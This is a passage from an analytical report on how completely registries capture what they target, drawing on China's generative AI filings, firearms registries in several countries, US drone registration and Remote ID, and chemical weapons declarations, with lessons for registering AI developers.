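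Xinhua's account is more useful on how officials found the products. The national regulator opened a special channel for public complaints. Beijing's office combined platforms' self-checks with routine patrols, technical screening and follow-up of tips. Guangdong's office ran technical patrols, had people review the results, and then inspected companies or called them in for a warning. These methods all start from something the public can see or use.

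App stores help enforce the filing requirement. Huawei added a check on generative AI filing and labelling to its app review. In the campaign's second phase, Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo set strict entry rules for developers and retested samples of apps already on sale, as Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reported. Checking at the store is efficient because developers have to submit their apps there, and a reviewer can ask for the filing number before anyone downloads the app. McKernon and colleagues' proposed registry would rely mainly on customers to make that check, and they have less time and reason to do it. However, app store review doesn't cover services that run only on a website.

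In the publicized cases, sanctions mostly follow a refusal to cooperate. In the second phase, providers that would not correct violations in their products faced warnings, fines, removal or closure. The inspectors in 朱 and 吕's example wanted the company to complete its paperwork and fix the product. If most companies comply when inspectors ask for such corrections, a campaign can enlarge the registry with few punishments.

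The timing of new registrations fits this explanation. Local offices registered 95 applications in the four months before the 2026 campaign and 425 in the six months after it began, roughly three times as many per month. Filings also rose, but less sharply. The campaign is probably part of the reason, since an app maker told to register can use the lighter procedure. But Chinese companies may also have launched more AI apps in those months, and local offices announce registrations in batches, such as the 106 that Beijing announced together in November.

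### Why the totals give no coverage rate

China publishes how many services are registered, but calculating a coverage rate also requires an estimate of how many should be, and the campaign figures give little basis for one. The two lists together had 1,398 entries when the 2026 campaign began. If officials found every unregistered service that should have been on a list, and these made up 1% of the 14,000 products in the campaign's first phase, coverage at the start would have been about 91%. At 10%, it would have been about 50%. Officials have not published the actual share, and they are unlikely to have found every such service.

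The count of entries is cumulative, so it may include services that have since closed. One company can have several entries, and a widely used chatbot counts the same as a minor shopping assistant. A rise from 748 filings to 1,245 could reflect more companies obeying the rule, more services, or both.

The registry probably covers a much larger share of the best-known public chatbots than of small apps. A chatbot with millions of users is hard to hide, and its developer needs app stores, advertising and paying customers.

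### Models and dangers outside the scheme

Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA's English translation) limits the measures to services for the public in mainland China. 朱 and 吕 conclude that a tool open only to a company's own staff generally needs neither filing nor registration. A laboratory could therefore train the most capable model in China, use it only to speed up its own research, and lawfully stay off both lists. Patrols and app-store checks would not reveal the model, since it would not be offered to the public. Finding it would take other methods, such as examining records of chips or electricity.

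A Chinese company that serves only customers abroad falls outside the measures for the same reason. The rules are less clear for open-weight models. Anyone who uses one to offer a service to the Chinese public has to file, but a developer that publishes the weights and runs no service of its own may not have to. If so, officials would learn of the model through filings by those who use it.

The safety review mainly concerns what a service produces. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, a translation of a document supporting the 2023 measures, requires providers to submit an assessment report with their filing. It defines "illegal and unhealthy information" using a list of 29 types of risk. McKernon and colleagues judge that the registry is primarily a tool for aligning algorithms with the Communist Party's political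 and social agenda. The cases officials publicized in the second phase of the 2026 campaign support this view. They concerned distorted versions of classic novels, fake disaster footage, impersonation, violent or sexual material, harm to children and automated posting.

Some of the work relates to more serious misuse. Xinhua reports that during the first phase, the developer MiniMax blocked attempts to use AI to write viruses and phishing software, and officials removed nine non-compliant open-source datasets. Because filing already requires companies to describe their models and safety measures, the regulator could ask them for tests of hacking or biological-weapons skills without building a new registry. It would first have to extend the filing requirement beyond public services to get the same information about a model that a laboratory does not offer to the public.

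## Firearms registries and the guns left off them

Chinese officials can search app stores and websites for AI services that haven't registered. Police can't search for unregistered guns this way, because most guns are kept in private homes. Firearms registries therefore show how many people register when the state can't easily identify those who don't. Registration has ranged from about 2% of the guns subject to one law to nearly 80% of the people subject to another. Much of the difference comes from whether officials already had a list of the owners.

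### New sales and guns already at home

A government can record guns as people buy them, or it can ask people to report the guns they already own. Recording sales is much easier, because a dealer has a business to protect and a buyer can't get a gun from an honest dealer without leaving a record. Canada's Criminal Code of 1892 required anyone who sold a pistol to record the buyer's name, the date and enough detail to identify the gun, according to an evaluation by the federal police, the RCMP (2010).

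Officials have no such opportunity with a rifle bought ten years earlier. Its owner has to hear about the new law, work out whether it covers the rifle, and send the state information that it probably couldn't get any other way. An owner who does nothing keeps the rifle and may never hear from the police.

A registry of new sales stays incomplete for a long time, because guns last for decades. If a country has 1 million guns and people buy 40,000 new ones a year, a registry that captures every new sale will have 400,000 entries after ten years. That is 29% of the 1.4 million guns then in the country, assuming nobody scraps any. Recording second-hand sales would fill the registry faster, but lawmakers who want a complete list within a few years have to ask existing owners to register the guns they already have.

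### American registries of assault weapons

In New York, the legal category "assault weapon" covers guns with a detachable magazine and at least one military feature, such as a folding stock or flash suppressor. The state's SAFE Act banned their sale in 2013, but people who already owned one could keep it if they registered it with the State Police by April 2014. *Massive noncompliance with SAFE Act* (Smith, 2019) recounts that the state refused to say how many had done so until a radio host won the figures in court after two years of litigation. According to The Trace, a news site that covers gun violence, 23,847 owners had registered 44,485 weapons.

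News reports usually compare that total with an estimate of 1 million from the National Shooting Sports Foundation, the firearms industry's trade association. They disagree about what the million refers to. Smith says guns, which makes coverage 4.4%, while The Trace says owners, which makes it 2.4%. The foundation's estimate may be the best available, since its members know what they have sold, but the industry also benefits from a high estimate because it makes the guns look popular and the law look futile. GBH (2015) reported that nobody knew the true number. If New Yorkers had only 200,000 such guns, the state would have registered 22% of them.

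Owners can also legally reduce the number of guns that must be registered by selling a rifle out of state or removing the features that made it an assault weapon. The Trace reports that California's rules have lagged behind gun modifications. An estimate of how many assault weapons people owned when a law passed may therefore overstate how many they had to register a year later.

Connecticut passed a similar law in 2013, and owners registered more than 50,000 weapons. A Hartford Courant columnist, citing industry analysts, wrote that "the most conservative estimates" put the unregistered ones at "perhaps as high as 350,000". The wording leaves unclear whether this is a low or a high estimate, but it would put coverage at about 12.5%. California's first registration period, which ended in 1990, brought in about 7,000 of an estimated 300,000 guns, though The Trace gives no source for that estimate.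 California's list later grew to 145,253 guns, against a supposed 1 million in circulation, but the state had meanwhile widened the definition of covered guns, so the two rates aren't comparable.

Estimates of compliance with Illinois's 2023 gun ban can vary widely depending on how many owners are assumed to be affected. The ban let existing owners keep their guns if they registered by 1 January 2024. By then more than 29,000 people had registered, about 1.2% of the state's 2.4 million licensed gun owners, according to the Chicago public radio station WBEZ. Most licence holders probably never owned a banned weapon, so the 1.2% that newspapers and campaigners often quote as a compliance rate is probably too low. In a national poll that WBEZ cites, 20% of gun owners said they had an AR-15, the best-selling rifle of the banned type. If the same were true of Illinois licence holders, about 480,000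 people should have registered and 6% did. Gun advocates and experts put the number of affected owners only in the tens of thousands. If it were 60,000, about half had registered.

| Registry | Registered | Total, and who supplied it | Coverage | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York assault weapons, 2013–14 law | 44,485 guns | 1 million guns, from the industry's trade association | 4.4% | Smith |
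| Connecticut, 2013 law | 50,000 guns | 400,000 guns, using industry analysts' highest figure | 12.5% | The Trace |
| California, 1990 | 7,000 guns | 300,000 guns, source unnamed | 2.3% | The Trace |
| Illinois, January 2024 | 29,000 people | 2.4 million licensed owners, from state records | 1.2% | WBEZ |
| Illinois, January 2024 | 29,000 people | 480,000 owners, extrapolated from a national poll | 6% | WBEZ |

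Even by the higher estimates of compliance, most of the guns in New York, Connecticut and California were unregistered. Owners had little reason to fear punishment. Police in New York had made 11 arrests for failing to register an otherwise legal assault weapon, and 52 of the state's 62 counties had passed resolutions against the law. In Illinois, more than 80 county sheriffs said they would not enforce the ban, including the sheriff of White County, where 23 of more than 4,300 licensed owners registered anything.

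Some Illinois owners may have been confused as well as defiant. The state police didn't formally adopt the detailed rules, including the list of guns to register, until two weeks after the deadline. Another 6,200 people registered during January, raising the total by about a fifth. The law set no penalty for filing late, although counties could treat a late registration as invalid.

### When the state already has the names

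New York got a far better response from handgun owners under the same SAFE Act. Unlike rifle owners, they already needed a licence. Everyone licensed before 2013 had to confirm their details with the State Police by the end of January 2018. GBH (2018) reported that the rule affected more than 370,000 people and that 81,000 had not responded by the deadline. About 78% had therefore responded, although GBH rounds the share who had not to 20%.

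Handgun owners did not appear to like the law any better. A talk-radio host told listeners that the government shouldn't have master lists of gun owners, and owners at gun shows were asking whether they really had to comply. But the state already had their names, and anyone who ignored the deadline risked losing a permit they needed. The law also made failure to respond a felony, though police said they would not bring criminal charges for the time being. County licence records were often out of date, so some of the missing 81,000 may have moved or died.

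The 78% covers a narrower group than the rates for assault weapons. It includes only people who had already obeyed the licensing law, so it can't show how many New Yorkers kept a handgun without a licence.

### Canada's long-gun registry

Canada tried to register every gun in the country. It had required owners to register handguns since 1934, and in 1995 Parliament extended the requirement to all firearms, including ordinary hunting rifles and shotguns. Owners had until January 2001 to get a licence and until January 2003 to register their guns.

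Canada's firearms programme became notorious for its cost. The Auditor General's *Canadian Firearms Program* (2006) put the net cost at C$946 million between 1995 and March 2005. That figure includes licensing millions of owners, so the registry alone cost less. From 2004 the government capped spending on registration at C$25 million a year, under a third of the programme's annual funding of C$82.3 million.

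The auditors had abandoned an examination of the programme's finances in 2002 because the data was too unreliable. By 2006 the accounts had improved, but the agency in charge still didn't know how many of its registration records were incomplete and was relying on volunteers to check them. Its replacement computer system was expected to cost at least C$90 million, about a third of it because of delays. Developers had started work on the system before the legislation and regulations were in place, when the rules could still change.

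Canadians also argued about how many guns the registry had missed. In remarks on openparliament.ca, a minister accused the previous government of repeatedly lowering its estimate of the country's long guns so that compliance would appear to rise. In his hypothetical example, owners had registered 1 million of 14 million guns, or 7%. Halving the estimated total would double the rate to 14% even if no one registered another gun. He offered no estimate of his own, and he had a political reason to discredit the registry. He preferred licensing, which screens owners without listing their guns.

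Canada's Parliament abolished the long-gun registry in 2012 and ordered its records destroyed. It kept owner licensing and the older registry of handguns and other restricted weapons. Eight years later, the government began banning semi-automatic rifles, including the Ruger Mini-14. The abolished registry had covered that rifle, but officials no longer had those records to show who owned one.

### The rifles Canadians declared in 2026

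Between January and March 2026, the government asked individuals to declare the newly banned guns in return for compensation. By the deadline, 37,869 owners had declared more than 67,000 guns (Government of Canada, *Declaration period for the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program closing*, 2026), and the count later passed 68,000. CFJC Today's *Feds say more than 51,000 firearms reported as compensation program nears close* (2026) gave a total of about 51,000 on 23 March, so about a quarter of the declarations came in the last eight days. A coverage rate calculated shortly before a deadline can therefore be much too low.

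The government had set aside money for 136,000 guns. If that was the total, owners declared half. The Canadian Coalition for Firearm Rights, which opposes the ban, says the true number is much higher. Wilson (2026) says in *WITHDRAW from the ASFCP*, which the coalition published, that the official target rose from 136,000 to 151,000 and then 155,000. If the total was 155,000, owners declared 44%. The public safety minister stood by 136,000 and accused the gun lobby of spreading misinformation. Each side had an interest in its own number, since a lower total makes the scheme look more successful.

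None of these percentages is a registration rate. An owner who registered an assault weapon in New York could keep it, while a Canadian who declared one was offering to give it up or have it permanently disabled. Canadians could also comply without declaring anything, by disabling the gun at their own expense, handing it in without compensation or exporting it. The government has extended the amnesty until 90 days after the Supreme Court rules on the ban, probably in 2027 (Government of Canada, *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes*, 2026), so an owner who hasn't declared a rifle may be waiting for the judgment.

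Laws passed by Alberta and Saskatchewan also obstructed the scheme. Albertans declared 7,334 guns and people in Saskatchewan 1,255, according to the Government of Canada's *Number of assault-style firearms declared by province and territory* (2026). The gun-control group PolySeSouvient's *Bilan du gouvernement Carney en matière de contrôle des armes à feu* (2026) reports that officials have left about 8,600 declared guns in the two provinces uncollected, which is roughly all of them. The federal government has not published how many guns it recovered nationally.

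Firearms businesses claimed compensation for more than 61,900 guns in the second phase of their own programme, after handing over 12,000 in the first. Together, that is more guns than all the individual owners declared. A shop can't sell its banned rifles, but it can recover money by reporting them. The government has not said how many banned guns businesses held, so nobody outside it can calculate what share of them the programme covered.

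### New Zealand's five-year registry

New Zealand is building a registry of existing guns from a list of licensed owners. The registry opened on 24 June 2023, and individual licence holders have until 24 June 2028 to register every gun they have or declare that they have none. Businesses have until June 2029, according to the Firearms Safety Authority. Like the EU's filings for exempt AI systems, declarations of "none" distinguish licence holders with nothing to register from those who haven't replied. Illinois couldn't make that distinction.

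Most owners have to register their guns before the final deadline. Someone who buys a gun has 30 days to register it and all the others they have, according to TheLawyerMag's *Government releases regulations for the first comprehensive Digital Firearms Registry*. The Firearms Safety Authority (2025) lists other events that bring the deadline forward, including buying ammunition, changing address and renewing a licence.

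These events account for most of the early registrations. By the end of January 2025, 72,000 people had registered, 31% of active licence holders, but only about 30% of them had done so before an event required it, according to the NZ Herald's *In the past we only had a partial picture*. After nineteen months, then, about 9% of licence holders had registered unprompted. More might have volunteered without the events, since the final deadline was still three years away, but 9% is much closer to the American results than to the registry's overall rate.

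New Zealand Police's *NZ gaining a complete picture of all lawfully-held firearms* (2026) reports that 138,115 of 219,955 licence holders, or 63%, had registered in June 2026, with 683,435 guns between them. The Firearms Safety Authority's *Firearms Public Dashboard* (2026) shows that the number of guns had risen to 715,982 by 31 August. It also counts 153,311 registered holders, which would be 70% of active licences, but this count may include people whom the June figure left out. Many of the remaining owners have until 2028 to register, so they are not necessarily breaking the law.

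Police expect 1.1 million guns on the registry by the deadline. That is about what the total would be if every licence holder had five guns, the average among licence holders who have already registered. Those who haven't registered may own fewer, especially if they rarely buy guns or ammunition. The registry covers only lawfully held guns, so even if every licence holder complies, it will leave out guns held by people without a licence.

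About one in three entries has also needed some correction, and 1.7% are duplicates, as the Firearms Safety Authority acknowledged in June. Two people often register the same gun, for example when one owns it and a friend stores it. Inspectors compare the guns in an owner's safe with the registry when the owner renews a licence. Without these checks, duplicates would make the registry look more complete than it is.

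ACT, a party in the coalition government that replaced the Arms Act in 2026, remained opposed to the registry. The registry survived because ACT's coalition partners wanted to keep it. Canada's experience shows that opponents can abolish a registry and its records after the state has paid most of the setup cost.

The Small Arms Survey, a research centre in Geneva, estimated in 2018 that civilians worldwide had 857 million firearms and that about 100 million of them, or 12%, were registered. Many owners live in places that don't require registration, so the 12% isn't a compliance rate. The United States, for example, has no general national registry, and its civilians had an estimated 393 million of the guns. The 12% is also rough, because the survey had to estimate many countries' totals from incomplete records.

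### How unregistered guns come to light

Police find some unregistered guns after a crime. They can trace a registered gun to its last recorded owner, even if a thief has since sold it, but with an unregistered gun they learn that the registry has a gap and often can't tell who failed to register. Opponents of New Zealand's registry argue that criminals rub off the serial numbers. The NZ Herald article disputes this, citing a 2024 stocktake of more than 7,100 seized and surrendered guns in police stations.

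Unregistered guns are hard to find if nobody has used them in a crime. The sheriff's office in Cook County, which includes Chicago, supported the Illinois ban and planned to enforce it. But it told WBEZ that it could find an unregistered gun only by searching a home or car on suspicion of a crime, and that warrants to look for one were very hard to get. Without a record of what somebody bought, officers have little evidence to show a judge.

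Other unregistered guns are discovered when they change hands. Under Canada's system, the authorities had to approve a transfer by sale, barter, gift or inheritance and issue the new owner a certificate. An heir who found an unregistered rifle in a relative's house therefore had to report it to own it lawfully. A second-hand buyer who wanted a valid certificate would also expect the seller to have one. These checks take little effort, but they may come decades after the original owner should have registered the gun, and they depend on the new owner being more law-abiding than the old one.

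### Registration as a step towards confiscation

Many owners stay off registries because they expect the government to use the list later to take their guns. Critics of the SAFE Act told GBH in 2015 that registration was the first step towards confiscation. An owner who believes this can still be careful and law-abiding in other respects. Registering is also hard to undo, since a new government can change the rules and will already have the owner's address.

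Canada's experience gives some support to the fear that registered guns will later be taken. Its government banned models that people had bought legally, then asked owners to identify themselves so that it could buy the guns or have them disabled. Compensation makes this less harsh than seizure, but owners must still dispose of the guns if the ban survives in court. A promise that registrants may keep their guns is less credible because a legislature generally can't bind its successors.

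Owners also worry about punishment for earlier failures to register. The head of the Illinois State Rifle Association told WBEZ that people feared incriminating themselves by entering their details in the state's system, and that some were moving guns out of state instead. An owner who comes forward after the deadline admits to having broken the law. Unless the government offers an amnesty, waiting longer means admitting to a longer violation.

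The U.S. Supreme Court's *Haynes v. United States* (1968) dealt with an extreme version of this problem. The National Firearms Act applied to weapons that Congress associated with gangsters, such as machine guns, silencers and short-barrelled shotguns. People who had made, imported or acquired one in accordance with the Act didn't have to register it again, so the duty to register fell mainly on people whose weapons had an illegal history. To comply, they had to send the government their name, their address and the weapon's usual location, in effect confessing to a crime.

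Haynes, charged with possessing an unregistered weapon, invoked the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination. The Court held that a proper claim of the privilege is a full defence to a charge of failing to register such a weapon or of possessing it unregistered. It declined the government's suggestion that it instead limit how prosecutors could use registration information. The ruling protected people from punishment for refusing to supply evidence against themselves. It did not exempt criminals from gun laws, and the Court accepted that Congress could regulate and tax these weapons.

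Congress changed the Act later in 1968. It moved the duty to register from the possessor to the maker, importer or person transferring the weapon, as an appeals court explained in *United States v. Samuel Lawrence Ramsey*. It also barred prosecutors from using the information against the person who supplied it, unless it was false. The Supreme Court upheld the new version in *United States v. Freed* (1971). The registry could then collect information from people acting lawfully, as a weapon entered the market or changed hands.

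### Gun owners and AI companies

An AI company that failed to register would get little help from *Haynes*, because American courts don't let corporations claim the privilege against self-incrimination. The case could matter if a law also applied to individuals who modify models at home. A company that filed late would still have to admit a violation. New York's daily penalty is too small to determine whether a large developer files, but a short amnesty would remove even that reason not to.

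The low registration rate for assault weapons is a poor guide to how many large AI developers would register. A company training a frontier model needs employees, investors and a continuing supply of equipment, while a rifle owner needs none of these and can keep the gun in a cupboard for thirty years. The company also has lawyers who read new statutes, and it can't rely on a sympathetic county sheriff to overlook a failure to register when a single state office handles enforcement. Canada's firearms businesses are a closer comparison than its private gun owners because they have stock to account for and money to recover, although the registry's true coverage of them is unknown.

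New training runs resemble new gun sales, because a developer usually has to buy chips or rent computing power first, and the seller can record the transaction. Copies of models whose weights are already public resemble guns people already own, because officials have no complete list of who has them. A registry that began with future training runs would avoid the hardest part of the task, but it would leave those copies out.

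New Zealand's method could transfer to AI more directly. A regulator could start with the customers of chip sellers and cloud companies, ask each one to register a model or declare that it has none, and require a fuller filing at its next large purchase. Chip buyers, unlike gun owners, don't need a licence, so the initial list would be less complete. Officials could still calculate what share of the listed companies had answered and send reminders to the rest.

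The regulator would need to publish how it estimated the number of developers missing from the registry. AI companies know the most about who is training large models, just as gun makers know the most about gun sales, and they could use that knowledge to push the estimate up and make a law they dislike look unworkable. Officials would be tempted to leave uncertain cases out of the total so they could report better coverage. If the regulator named its sources and gave a range, outsiders could see whether a rising registration rate came from more registrations or from a lower estimate of the total number of developers.

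## Drone registration and remote identification

A drone is harder to hide than a gun kept at home because it has to fly to be useful, usually where other people can see it. Since 2023 the United States has taken advantage of this by requiring most drones to broadcast an identifying signal in flight. The registry that links these signals to owners dates from 2015, and its published totals don't show what share of owners have registered.

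### A five-dollar registration

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened its online registry on 21 December 2015 to hobbyists whose drones weigh between 250 grams and 25 kilograms. A $5 registration lasts three years and covers all of a hobbyist's drones. Commercial operators, who joined the online system in April 2016, must register each aircraft separately. *More Drones Are Now Registered With the Government Than Airplanes* (Vanian, 2016) reported more than 325,000 registrations within seven weeks, compared with 320,000 registered piloted aircraft.

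In *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017), a case brought by the hobbyist John Taylor, a federal appeals court struck down the FAA's drone registration rule for hobbyists because a 2012 law barred the agency from making new rules about model aircraft. Congress restored the requirement that December. Soon afterwards the registry passed one million entries, 878,000 of them for hobby drones, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The registry survived because Congress gave it a firmer legal basis, which it never gave the federal AI reporting requirement in Executive Order 14110.

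The 250-gram threshold leaves out many drones. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), an FAA-funded study by three universities, found that 32% of the 2,187 detected drones it sorted by weight were under 250 grams. Owners have to register drones this light only if they use them for work. The UK lowered its threshold from 250 grams to 100 grams on 1 January 2026. Anyone flying a drone of 100 grams or more outdoors there now needs a flyer ID, which requires passing a test.

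Lowering the registration threshold can make coverage look worse at first. If 80 of 100 owners have registered and a new rule extends to 50 more owners who haven't, coverage falls from 80% to 53% even though nobody has left the registry.

### Owners, aircraft and expired entries

The FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025) reported 837,513 registered drones in November 2025. That total counts both aircraft and people, because each of the 453,635 commercial registrations covers one aircraft, while each of the 371,334 recreational registrations covers one person. The other 12,544 are paper registrations. Commercial registration doesn't reliably indicate commercial use. In the FAA's 2025 survey, 27% of operators on the commercial registry had flown only for fun and 8% hadn't flown at all.

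The FAA's published totals once included lapsed registrations. Rupprecht (2021), an aviation lawyer, noticed in *American drone registration decline* that the totals fell by more than half after the FAA issued its rule on broadcast signals. He concluded that the agency had switched from counting every drone ever registered to counting current registrations. The FAA's 2026 forecast puts recreational registrations since 2015 at more than 1.66 million, but current registrants for 2025 at only 323,079. China's list of AI services is also cumulative.

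The FAA estimates how many hobby drones are in use by asking registered owners how many they fly and multiplying the average by the number of registrants. About 70,000 of the 321,696 recreational and commercial operators invited to take the 2025 survey did so. The FAA's forecast gives the size of the recreational fleet as 1.59 million drones in its text and 1.55 million in its table.

Neither figure follows from the averages given in the explanation. Those averages are 2.8 drones for each of the 296,277 people who had registered up to two devices with a broadcast signal and 5.0 for each of the other 26,802, for a total of about 964,000 drones. A total of 1.59 million would require about 4.9 drones per person, which the forecast gives elsewhere as the survey average. The FAA's low and high estimates are 410,000 and 1.93 million.

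All of these estimates start from people who have registered at some point. People who never registered don't receive the survey, and their drones aren't counted in the estimated fleet, so dividing registrations by the estimate would not give a compliance rate.

Customs records are independent of the registry but hard to compare with it. In 2024 the country imported about 155,000 drones weighing between 250 grams and 25 kilograms. That year operators registered about 135,600 new commercial aircraft, and about 69,700 new hobbyists signed up. Registrations exceeded imports partly because commercial operators must also register lighter drones and people can register drones bought in earlier years. Comparing the two requires serial numbers, or at least the same unit in both sets of records.

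### What a drone broadcasts

Owners must mark their registration number on the drone, but *Towards 6G with Connected Sky* (2021) points out that the sticker would be hard to read from the ground. The FAA's solution is Remote ID, which it calls a "digital license plate". Manufacturers generally had to build it into new drones from September 2022, and operators had to use it from September 2023. The FAA delayed enforcing the operators' deadline until March 2024 because add-on transmitters were scarce and it hadn't processed many applications for exempt flying areas.

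A drone with built-in Remote ID broadcasts its serial number, or a temporary session number, at least once a second over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. It also broadcasts its position, altitude and speed, the time, any emergency status, and the pilot's position. An add-on transmitter gives the take-off point instead of the pilot's position, so it is less useful for finding a pilot who has moved since take-off.

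Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive the message. It doesn't contain the owner's name, and only the FAA can connect the serial number to a registration. A neighbour can therefore report a particular drone without learning who owns it.

The FAA had also proposed sending the same information over the internet to a central service, but dropped the idea after public opposition and technical problems. A broadcast is cheaper and works without a phone network, but it leaves no record unless someone has a receiver nearby. Pierce Aerospace, which supplied ASSURE's receivers, estimates their range at about 3 nautical miles in cities and 7 in the countryside. At 3 nautical miles, one receiver covers about 97 square kilometres, so a city of 1,000 square kilometres would need at least eleven, and more to avoid gaps.

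### From a serial number to an owner

The next step, matching the serial number to a registration, was slow when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined it. According to GAO's *Drones* (2024), a police officer had to send the number to one of 25 FAA agents, who also worked on drug smuggling and other cases. The agents typically replied within 48 hours, but most of the flights that ASSURE recorded lasted less than 35 minutes.

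All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO spoke to said going through an agent would significantly delay their response. State, local and tribal police knew little about Remote ID, and one large city force had expected direct access to owners' details. The FAA planned to let about 6,000 of its own inspectors and technicians search the registry, but that wouldn't have provided answers in real time either.

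Officials were developing a faster system that would connect an FAA interface to the registry with a Department of Homeland Security app for police. Neither agency had a timetable, and the FAA hadn't begun testing its interface because there was no app to connect to it. GAO recorded an FAA lookup interface called DiSCVR in its January 2026 follow-up. Even before the system was ready, an officer with a receiver could walk to the controller's broadcast position and speak to the pilot without knowing who owned the drone.

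Matching also fails if the owner hasn't entered the serial number. Hobbyists have to list each drone with built-in Remote ID, even though one registration covers them all. ASSURE reported that in April 2025, 50% of commercial registrations and 31% of recreational ones listed Remote ID equipment. Its researchers thought it highly likely that owners were flying Remote ID equipment they hadn't listed. If so, some drones were broadcasting serial numbers that the FAA couldn't link to anyone.

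Even a perfect match is reliable only if the signal is genuine. *TBRD* (2025) notes that the rules don't require any way to authenticate the message, and *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) warns that someone could broadcast a false position and cause other drones to lose safe separation. *TBRD* proposes attaching a code to each message and releasing the key only once it is too late for a forger to use it. This would make it harder to impersonate a registered drone, but a pilot could still switch the transmitter off.

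### Drones that send no signal

Justice Department officials told GAO that Remote ID might help the FBI separate registered drones from unregistered ones flown for criminal purposes. When an observer sees a drone but receives no signal, the absence needs explaining, but there may be a lawful reason for it. The drone may weigh less than 250 grams and be flying for fun, or it may be in an exempt area. The FAA can also waive the requirement for aeronautical research, according to Flying's *FAA Remote ID Rule for Drones Takes Full Effect*. Or the receiver may be too far away.

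When some drones are exempt from broadcasting, silence is weaker evidence of a violation, especially if compliance is high. Suppose 100 drones fly over a town, 20 of them exempt and silent. If 60 of the other 80 broadcast, 40 drones are silent and half of those are breaking the rule. If 76 of the 80 broadcast, 24 are silent and four of those, or 17%, are breaking it. Police then have fewer silent drones to check, but each is more likely to be exempt. Hadfield and colleagues' argument that unregistered AI developers merit a closer look has the same limitation if many developers are exempt.

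Measuring compliance in the air requires a second sensor, such as a camera or radar, that also detects drones that aren't broadcasting. ASSURE's study didn't have one. It analysed signals picked up from late 2023 to late 2024 by fixed receivers near airports and other aviation sites, mainly in Indiana and at Daytona Beach in Florida. One part of the analysis covered 6,037 flights. The data are useful for studying behaviour, but they can't show how many drones flew without broadcasting, because the sample included only drones that were broadcasting.

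In one case, the receivers recorded a drone hitting the Salesforce Tower in Indianapolis at about 658 feet. The researchers identified it from its serial number as a DJI Mini 3, which weighs about 249 grams. They could follow its fall to the ground but couldn't establish why it crashed. If the pilot was flying for fun, the owner didn't have to register a drone that light, so it may have broadcast a good signal without being in the registry.

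Officials can learn more from a drone's signal when they can compare it with other records. Embry-Riddle's *Most Drones in Controlled Airspace Lack FAA Approval* reports a 2019 study in which researchers compared 271 detected flights with approvals from the FAA's automated system for airspace near airports. They found a matching approval for 19 flights, or 7%. Some of the others may have had permission by another route, so 93% is an upper limit on the share of unauthorised flights in that sample.

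### Built-in transmitters and home-built aircraft

DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer market, built identification into its drones before American law required it, according to *TBRD*. Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations* summarises later ASSURE research, which found that DJI made more than 96% of detected drones. Its share of all American drones may be lower, since the researchers relied on Remote ID signals and so missed drones that weren't broadcasting. Still, one manufacturer's default setting can increase coverage more than reminding hundreds of thousands of owners. Among commercial registrations that listed Remote ID in April 2025, 81% had it built in and 19% used an add-on.

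Defaults help only if the equipment works. SkySafe (2024), which sells drone-detection services, tested seven manufacturers' products shortly before enforcement began and concluded that five wouldn't be ready. It could detect no Remote ID signal from one EXO drone sold as having the feature built in. An owner who had registered that drone and flown it in good faith could still have appeared to be evading the rules.

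Compliance is probably worst where owners have to add the Remote ID equipment themselves. Rupprecht Law checked the records of registered aircraft from DJI and three other makers, and found that 4,612, or 62%, appeared not to comply with Remote ID. Among aircraft whose model lacked a manufacturer's declaration of built-in Remote ID, only 0.39% appeared to comply by using an add-on. The sample was therefore about 7,500 aircraft, too few to include most of DJI's small consumer drones. All of these aircraft were on a registry, so many owners appear to have registered their aircraft without complying with Remote ID.

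People who build their own aircraft can use an add-on transmitter and move it from one aircraft to another. The signal then identifies the owner but not necessarily the aircraft. They can also fly without a transmitter in one of the FAA's recognised areas, which numbered 2,655 at the end of 2025. This suits many of them, since people in the FAA's survey who flew model aircraft but not drones averaged 143 flights a year, 120 of them at designated flying sites. The exemption spares them the cost of a transmitter while keeping most of their flights without one in places officials already know about.

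### An identifying signal for an AI model

Remote ID makes a registry more useful because an observer can trace a drone in the air back to its owner. Without a signal, officials mostly have to start with a known owner. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent would be an identifier attached to its answers or online actions. Chinese AI applications already display a filing number, but an operator could copy another service's number.

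A cryptographic signature would be harder to copy. The company running the model would sign each answer with a secret key, and the registry would publish the matching public key so that a customer's software could check the signature. As with Remote ID, the identifier could be public while the developer's contact details and technical filings stayed confidential. The signature would prove which company sent the answer, but not which model produced it. A company with one registered model could sign the output of an unregistered one, so officials would need to inspect its systems occasionally.

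DJI's example suggests putting this duty on the companies that host models for many customers. They could sign answers by default, and business software could reject unsigned ones. If an AI agent broke into a company's systems, a signed identifier in the traffic could lead investigators to the operator. Investigators would need the operator's details much faster than the 48 hours police typically waited for a drone owner's, because the agent might still be active.

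The comparison fails for models used only in-house, since outsiders never receive their answers. It is also weaker for models that serve the public, because a drone that broadcasts no identification is still recognizable as a drone, while unsigned text could come from a person, a small exempt model or a frontier model whose operator removed the signature. Open-weight models resemble home-built aircraft, since whoever runs a copy can leave the identifier off. But the FAA can confine model aircraft that don't broadcast identification to known flying sites, while a regulator has no similar way to control where people run a model they have already downloaded.

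## Chemical declarations, inspections and facilities that never filed

A chemical plant stays in one place, buys raw materials and usually files paperwork with several agencies for unrelated reasons. Regulators of dangerous chemicals can therefore check their registries against other records, and some can send inspectors inside. They have also dealt with parties that register and then file false information, a problem that firearms and drone registries rarely face.

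### What states must declare

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, has 193 member states. It bans chemical weapons and requires each state to declare civilian plants that handle chemicals a weapons programme could use. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations.

The treaty divides the chemicals into three lists, called schedules, described in the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). Schedule 1 contains poisons developed mainly as weapons, with little or no peaceful purpose. Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses, but companies don't make them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals can also be used in a weapons programme, but industry makes them in bulk. A further category covers plants that make ordinary organic chemicals and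 might be able to switch to more dangerous ones.

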